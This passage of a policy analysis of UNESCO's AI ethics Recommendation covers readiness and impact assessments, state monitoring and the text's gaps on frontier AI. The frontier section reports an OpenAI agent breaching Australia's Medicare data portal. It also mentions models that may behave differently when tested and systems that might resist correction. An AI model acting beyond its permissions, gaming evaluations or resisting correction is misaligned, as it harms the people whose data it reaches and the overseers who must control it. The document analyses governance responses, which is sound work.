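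A shortage of money may limit how far this goes. A private donor, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, supported the Indian report, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026). Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* describes "significant financial pressures" on the organisation at the board's 222nd session, where states also asked for clearer accounts of its spending. The departure of the United States at the end of 2026 will probably add to these pressures.

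### Assessing one system at a time

The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) examines a particular AI system, whereas the RAM examines a country. Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy software that flags possible benefit fraud. A RAM team would check whether the country has rules for buying AI and whether a wrongly accused person has a legal remedy. An EIA would examine the software itself, including how often it accuses honest claimants, whether its errors fall mainly on disabled people, and whether a claimant could understand and contest the result.

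Under paragraph 57, the ministry should start with much the same questions as in the proportionality test, including whether to use AI at all. Paragraphs 50 to 53 add effects on workers and the environment, citizen participation, and outside review. Monitoring should continue after the purchase, because software that worked well in a trial may do worse when the claimants or the benefit rules change.

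The two assessments can produce very different results in the same country, because a government with excellent laws can still buy a bad system, and a careful ministry can reject one that the law would allow. UNESCO connects them by presenting the EIA at the RAM's concluding workshop, where the national team discusses whether to adopt it. The RAM team must also check whether the national AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment in certain fields.

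Paragraph 57 calls for "self-assessment", so the ministry that wants the software would carry out the EIA itself, at least initially. External review could correct for this, and paragraph 58 suggests an independent AI ethics officer. But assessments need to be open to the public only "where appropriate", so a ministry could easily withhold an embarrassing result.

### Monitoring and state reporting

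States are also responsible for monitoring their own AI policies, and under paragraph 131 they should do so "credibly and transparently". Paragraph 134 lists options they "may wish to consider", such as an ethics commission or an observatory. The Recommendation does not create an international committee to examine their performance.

Paragraph 131 mentions a third tool besides the RAM and the EIA, a method for evaluating the effectiveness and efficiency of AI ethics policies before and after implementation. It would be the most useful of the three for judging the Recommendation itself, since a count of new laws cannot show whether they reduced any harm. But the Recommendation commits UNESCO to it less firmly. Paragraph 49 states that UNESCO "will" develop a readiness assessment, while paragraph 131 says only that UNESCO "can contribute" by developing the evaluation method. UNESCO's 2023 RAM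 document omitted the third tool, stating that the Recommendation mandated "two key tools", the RAM and the EIA.

UNESCO's Constitution requires member states to report on what they have done. In 2021 UNESCO said it would ask them to report regularly on "their progress and practices", according to Computer Weekly. UNESCO's totals for countries using its tools are much easier to find than a figure for how many states have reported. Even a full set of reports would be governments' own accounts of their conduct.

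An outside project, the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, comes closer to an independent check. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) draw on values, principles and policy areas from the Recommendation and related frameworks to build indicators for comparing countries. They built the index because, they argue, "commitments alone are insufficient" without institutions, oversight and ways to obtain redress. Now in its second edition, it has 38 indicators covering government policy, the work of civil society, and background conditions such as the rule of law.

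Unlike the RAM, the index scores and ranks countries. It also deducts points from governments that deploy AI systems posing an unacceptable risk, so good legislation cannot completely offset bad practice. This penalty answers one of the main objections to a readiness assessment. However, the index only partly matches UNESCO's text, as Adeleke and colleagues list no indicator for two of the eleven policy areas, international cooperation and health. The index also cannot isolate the Recommendation's influence, because a country that ignored UNESCO and copied good rules from elsewhere would score just as well.

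### Does a voluntary text change anything?

Critics object that governments can praise a voluntary text and carry on as before, and that companies can ignore it. The objection about companies is only partly fair to the text. Paragraph 51 calls for "enforceable transparency protocols" that extend to information of public interest held by private entities, and paragraph 55 for "strong enforcement mechanisms". Under paragraph 68, states should introduce liability rules where needed. But all of these clauses depend on states, so a company faces no penalty until a legislature passes a law and a regulator applies it.

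UNESCO accepts much of the critics' premise. Gabriela Ramos, then its assistant director-general for social and human sciences, wrote in the foreword to the RAM that the Recommendation is based on the belief that self-regulation is not enough. The dispute is therefore about whether a voluntary text, followed by advice and training, is a good way to get to binding law.

The readiness assessment is probably better suited to improving what governments buy than to controlling what the largest developers build. Okolo and Raji (2026) write in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the dominant technology companies are mainly in the United States and China, and that other countries often have to use systems designed for very different conditions. A roadmap for Bangladesh might help its ministries reject a poor product, but it would give them little influence over how an American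 company trains its next model. Paragraph 120 is meant to close this gap. Under it, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries without any. This rule would be valuable if governments enforced it.

Several governments say that the Recommendation has influenced them. A Colombian official explained at an international meeting how the country had integrated it into national strategies and policies, according to iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, said that the AI ethics principles his country launched in 2022 were in line with the Recommendation, Xinhua's Arabic service reported. Alghamdi also cited the Saudi data protection law, but the Recommendation is unlikely to have influenced it much, since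 both date from 2021.

Such statements are some evidence of influence, because a government that cites the Recommendation has at least read it. They are weak evidence that it caused a policy, because governments like to present existing plans as international cooperation and UNESCO welcomes this. Similar wording also proves little. A 2023 Kenyan bill that Okolo and Raji discuss has principles on safety, privacy, accountability and diversity, which all appear in the Recommendation, but most also appear in dozens of other lists.

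Other models also compete for influence. Okolo and Raji describe the "Brussels effect", through which European Union rules spread to other countries, and report that the African Union's AI strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act. They also note that a 2023 Nigerian AI bill has no provision on sustainability. They compare the bill with the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but sustainability is also one of UNESCO's ten principles. If the Recommendation had strongly shaped the bill, its drafters would probably have included sustainability.

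Better evidence would be a case in which a RAM report identified a specific gap, the government closed it with a law whose drafting papers cited the report, and similar countries without an assessment left the same gap open for longer. Chile may meet some of these conditions. But countries take part because they or UNESCO wanted it, so even a clear difference between them and other countries could reflect prior interest in AI policy.

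UNESCO's leaders described progress differently around the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which Saudi Arabia hosted in Riyadh from 15 to 17 September 2026. A week before the forum, Director-General Khaled El Enany said that countries were increasingly turning ethical principles into policies, strategies and institutions, according to Qatar News Agency's *UNESCO Chief Says AI Governance Requires Combined Global Efforts* (2026). El Enany's deputy, Åsa Regnér, was less upbeat at the opening, saying that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace," as quoted in Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because governments may be adopting more policies and still falling behind.

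Alghamdi told the forum that concern about the rapid development of advanced AI required turning UNESCO's principles into enforceable policies, with tools for managing risk and institutions able to apply them. This year Saudi Arabia launched a national framework for AI risk management and a scheme of AI ethics labels similar to the certification that paragraph 56 encourages. The Saudi government supports the Recommendation but agrees with its critics that principles need enforcement, which it wants states to provide.

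Alghamdi also said that countries should tailor their policies to national priorities and cultural contexts. The Recommendation allows some of this. Under paragraph 65, states should take full account of local customs and religious traditions, but they must also give due regard to the "precedence and universality of human rights". No one outside a government can make it apply the human rights requirement.

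## What the Recommendation says and omits about frontier AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021, such models mostly wrote text. By 2026 companies were running frontier models as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Researchers worry about dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. They also worry about loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In June 2026 a scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", whether by itself or because malicious people misuse it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Recommendation contains no comparable warning.

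### What the text leaves out

The terms "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "loss of control", "catastrophic", "weapon" and "incident" do not appear in the preamble or any of the 141 paragraphs. "Existential" appears once, in paragraph 17, where it describes humanity's need for a healthy environment.

The Recommendation also sets no threshold above which developers of the most powerful models take on extra duties. Regulators can base such a threshold on a model's tested abilities or on the computing power used to train it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Recommendation applies the same clauses to a library's chatbot and the most powerful model in the world, and officials have to judge from context how much more care the second one needs.

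Paragraph 2 comes closest to discussing long-term risk. It warns that AI systems could eventually challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", with effects on autonomy, worth and dignity. This concern is mostly about how people will see themselves, and only indirectly about whether they will stay in control. Paragraph 36 addresses control, but treats giving it up as something humans choose to do in limited contexts. Loss of control could happen without anyone choosing it, for example if a system resisted correction, or if people came to depend on it so heavily that they could no longer switch it off without serious harm. The Recommendation lists termination as a stage of the life cycle, but no clause requires developers to ensure that it remains possible.

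### How the scope narrowed

The experts' draft of September 2020 did not mention superintelligence or loss of control either, so governments did not delete these topics. But they did remove several other passages that would be useful now.

The final text replaced the draft's "weaponization" with "dual use", a term for technology with both civilian and military applications, and no later clause addresses that subject. It also limited paragraph 1 to issues "within UNESCO's mandate", a restriction the draft lacked. This was presumably out of caution, since most states would rather discuss weapons elsewhere.

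Three other passages disappeared:

- The draft's preamble called for cooperation so that AI strategies would not be "guided only by national and commercial interests and economic competition". The adopted version says only that ethical principles should guide national strategies.
- The draft told states to "develop and implement an international legal framework" for cooperation on AI. The final text has no such clause.
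- The draft encouraged states to set up "testing centres" to monitor and assess the impact of AI systems. Governments dropped these as well.

The first of these looks worst in hindsight. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that AI had set off an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

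But governments also added to the draft the aim of "stimulating the peaceful use of AI systems", now in paragraph 5, and some of the duties most relevant to frontier AI, including testing before release. Overall, they narrowed the range of subjects and made several duties stricter.

### Clauses that could still apply

Under paragraph 51, AI actors should broadly test systems "identified as potential risks to human rights" before releasing them on the market. This wording can cover a model that could help someone spread a deadly virus, because such a model threatens the right to life. The more important limit is the reference to the market, since the duty to test might never arise for a model that a company only uses internally, for example to write software or help build the next model. Noovo Info's *L'UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l'IA* (2026) reports that Canadian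 bank executives and regulators met in April 2026 to discuss the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too powerful to release to the public.

Paragraph 51 has other weaknesses. The developer does the testing, and the text does not specify what result would count as a failure. It also suggests testing "in real-world conditions if needed", which is sensible for a hiring tool but could be reckless for an agent that might break into other people's computers.

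The Recommendation partly covers unreleased models because paragraph 2(b) defines the AI system life cycle as beginning with research. The general duty to prevent harm in paragraph 27 therefore applies while a company is training a model or using it internally. But paragraph 27 does not specify which tests a developer should run or when to stop.

Paragraph 64 should eventually supply some of the detail. Under it, states and international organisations should develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that outsiders can assess systems objectively. States and companies should also keep funding research into safety and security risks, a duty that the draft placed only on states. For a frontier developer, this would mean paying for safety research and letting others judge its models against a common scale. The paragraph sets no deadline and assigns no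 particular body to write the standards. They are also hard to write, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

The strictest rule is in paragraph 86, in the policy area on the environment. It says there should be evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that its safeguards justify its use. Without such evidence, "the precautionary principle must be favoured", which normally means that uncertainty about a serious danger does not justify failing to guard against it. Governments added this sentence after the draft. Applied to frontier AI, it would put the burden of proof on the developer, much like a safety case, in which a company must argue from evidence that a system is safe enough to run. However, the paragraph begins with the energy and data that AI consumes and ends with environmental damage, so most officials would probably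 read the rule as environmental.

Paragraph 57 comes closest to giving states a power to stop an AI system. It says they should prohibit systems that would violate their human rights obligations, whereas the draft called for an assessment but not a prohibition. A government could rely on this paragraph to keep a model out of its ministries, but not to stop a company abroad from training the model. The wording is also better suited to a known defect than to a small chance of a very large disaster.

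The Recommendation also aims, in paragraph 8(c), to safeguard "the interests of present and future generations". The preamble cites UNESCO's 1997 declaration on responsibilities towards future generations, which calls on people alive today to strive to ensure the perpetuation of humankind. That declaration could support an argument that human extinction is within UNESCO's concerns. The aim has little practical effect for developers, because no later clause explains how to weigh the interests of people not yet born or who should represent them.

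### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Recommendation is fairly clear that someone has to be held responsible for this. Paragraphs 35 and 68 place responsibility on people or existing legal entities, so OpenAI could not escape blame by saying the agent acted on its own. Paragraph 42 divides responsibility among AI actors according to their roles. That would include the developer and anyone else who set the agent its task, though the paragraph gives no method for dividing the blame. Australia might share some of the blame, since under paragraph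 74 states should ensure "full security" for health data. Paragraph 42 also extends states' human rights obligations to AI actors "within their effective territory and control". For OpenAI that mainly means the United States, which was a UNESCO member in June but leaves at the end of the year.

The governments' edits improved the draft by widening its provision on redress. The draft covered only harms "caused to users", and an Australian patient might not have been a user of OpenAI's agent. Under the adopted paragraph 55, states should ensure that harms caused through AI systems are investigated and redressed, whoever suffers them. Paragraph 54 adds that AI governance should include "the possibility of mitigation and redress of harm across borders". But it creates no court or procedure, so Australia would have to rely on its own law and on cooperation from OpenAI and the American authorities.

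The three-month delay shows a larger gap in the Recommendation. Under paragraph 113, a platform that removes a user's post should promptly explain why, but no clause sets a similar duty for a company whose agent has broken into a government system. Paragraph 71 does call for ways to learn from mistakes and share best practices, but only as part of strategies for managing data.

Redress addresses harm that has already happened, so a nearly harmless breach calls for very little of it. But the same breach might be important to safety as evidence of what an agent can do, or will do without permission. The Recommendation does not say whether such evidence should lead anyone to restrict the agent, or who could order that.

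Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has answered two of these questions more directly. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government shut off the company's models in an emergency, and thought being able to stop a system should be a condition of buying it. Such a condition would give small states some bargaining power, but it would not necessarily have protected Australia, because an agent can use the internet to attack computers in a country that never bought it.

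### Is the text too narrow for frontier AI?

The best argument that the Recommendation suits only narrower systems rests less on its vocabulary than on its main tests, which depend on a system's purpose. Under paragraph 26, a method should be proportional to "a given legitimate aim", and under paragraph 70, transparency requirements should reflect a system's intended use and target audience. These tests suit software that sorts benefit claims, but a general-purpose model has no single aim, and it may be dangerous because of an ability that nobody intended it to have.

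*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that such capabilities can spread widely. The paper is not about UNESCO, but its argument implies that even a careful assessment of intended uses could miss the main risk. The assessment would also need a search for what the model can do and a rule for what happens if the search finds something alarming, and the Recommendation has neither.

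Defenders of the text can reply that its definition of AI is deliberately open. Paragraph 2 covers systems with "varying degrees of autonomy", and governments deleted a phrase that would have confined the text to features of AI "on which there is large international consensus". Paragraph 47 also calls for measures that take account of "shifts in technologies". Few people would dispute that this openness brings frontier models within the text's scope, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

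Another reply is that harms already happening deserve priority. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2023) argued this in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, their response to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They said the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected actual ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. The Recommendation has clauses on all three. For a government with a small budget, checking a discriminatory welfare system may well do more good than studying superintelligence.

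This reply was stronger in 2021 than it is now. The Medicare breach actually happened, and it involved both privacy, which the Recommendation covers at length, and an agent acting where it should not, which the text barely covers. Mottley's demand for a kill switch also suggests that not all leaders of small states see frontier risk as a rich country's concern. Governments do not always have to choose between the two kinds of harm, because some measures would help with both. An independent tester with access to a company's models, for example, could look for bias as well as hacking ability.

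The remaining defence of the omissions is that security is the job of other bodies. Paragraph 1 more or less says so, and UNESCO has no inspectors or weapons experts. This explains the omissions convincingly, but it justifies them only if other bodies do the work, and they have been slow. The General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI only in 2025 and has since appointed 40 experts to it, according to UN India. In November 2026 Guterres was still urging states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, Xinhua reported.

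### UNESCO's response to newer models

UNESCO's first major response to the new models came on 30 March 2023, days after the open letter on a training pause. In a press release, it called on governments to implement the Recommendation immediately and said that it provided all the necessary safeguards. That claim was too strong, because the letter was about whether companies should keep training more powerful systems, and no clause in the Recommendation gives a test for deciding that. UNESCO also published a paper in 2023 that used the Recommendation to examine foundation models such as ChatGPT, which developers can adapt to many uses.

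By September 2026, UNESCO's leadership was speaking more openly about loss of control. In an AFP interview that Noovo Info published in French, Director-General Khaled El Enany said that AI could get out of control "if we do not intervene". He also said that UNESCO should do more than produce texts, and that it was talking directly to the largest AI companies.

He proposed a modest role for UNESCO, describing it as "uniquely positioned" to become "a true moderator in this global debate", as quoted in Arab News' *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026). A moderator brings parties together without setting rules for them, so the role fits UNESCO's limited mandate and its experience of negotiating the Recommendation. UNESCO can also speak to governments and universities that companies and security agencies might overlook. But moderating a debate about frontier AI will be harder when the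 United States, where many leading developers are based, is no longer a member.

### What the UN asked of states in November 2026

Guterres went further than El Enany. At the close of the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, he called on states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). allAfrica lists six elements of the proposal, and each has a rough counterpart in the Recommendation.

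| What Guterres asked for | Closest clause in the Recommendation | What the clause lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Prevent and eliminate unwanted harms (27) | Any specific measure |
| Common approaches to testing | Test risky systems before market release (51) | A common method |
| Clear safeguards and standards | Measurable, testable levels of safety (64) | The levels themselves |
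| Basic transparency requirements | Clear requirements for transparency and explainability (70) | A duty to report incidents |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | External review as part of impact assessments (53) | Any focus on advanced models |
| Support for every country | Readiness assessment and other help from UNESCO (49) | A dedicated fund |

States had therefore accepted most of these aims in 2021, in general, non-binding terms. The new elements are the focus on the most advanced models, the deadline and the greater emphasis on independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Such openness would address the silence that followed the Medicare breach. Mottley said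 that participants at the summit had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which states the problem more directly than anything in UNESCO's text.

The prospects for binding rules, at least, are poor. AFP's report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. It added that American regulators were unlikely to intervene, and that American technology executives had agreed in September to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to persuade states to meet the deadline. Market access is one possible source of pressure. According to allAfrica, French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris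 Call for AI Security before they can sell their systems. A country with a large market could impose such a condition without American or Chinese agreement.
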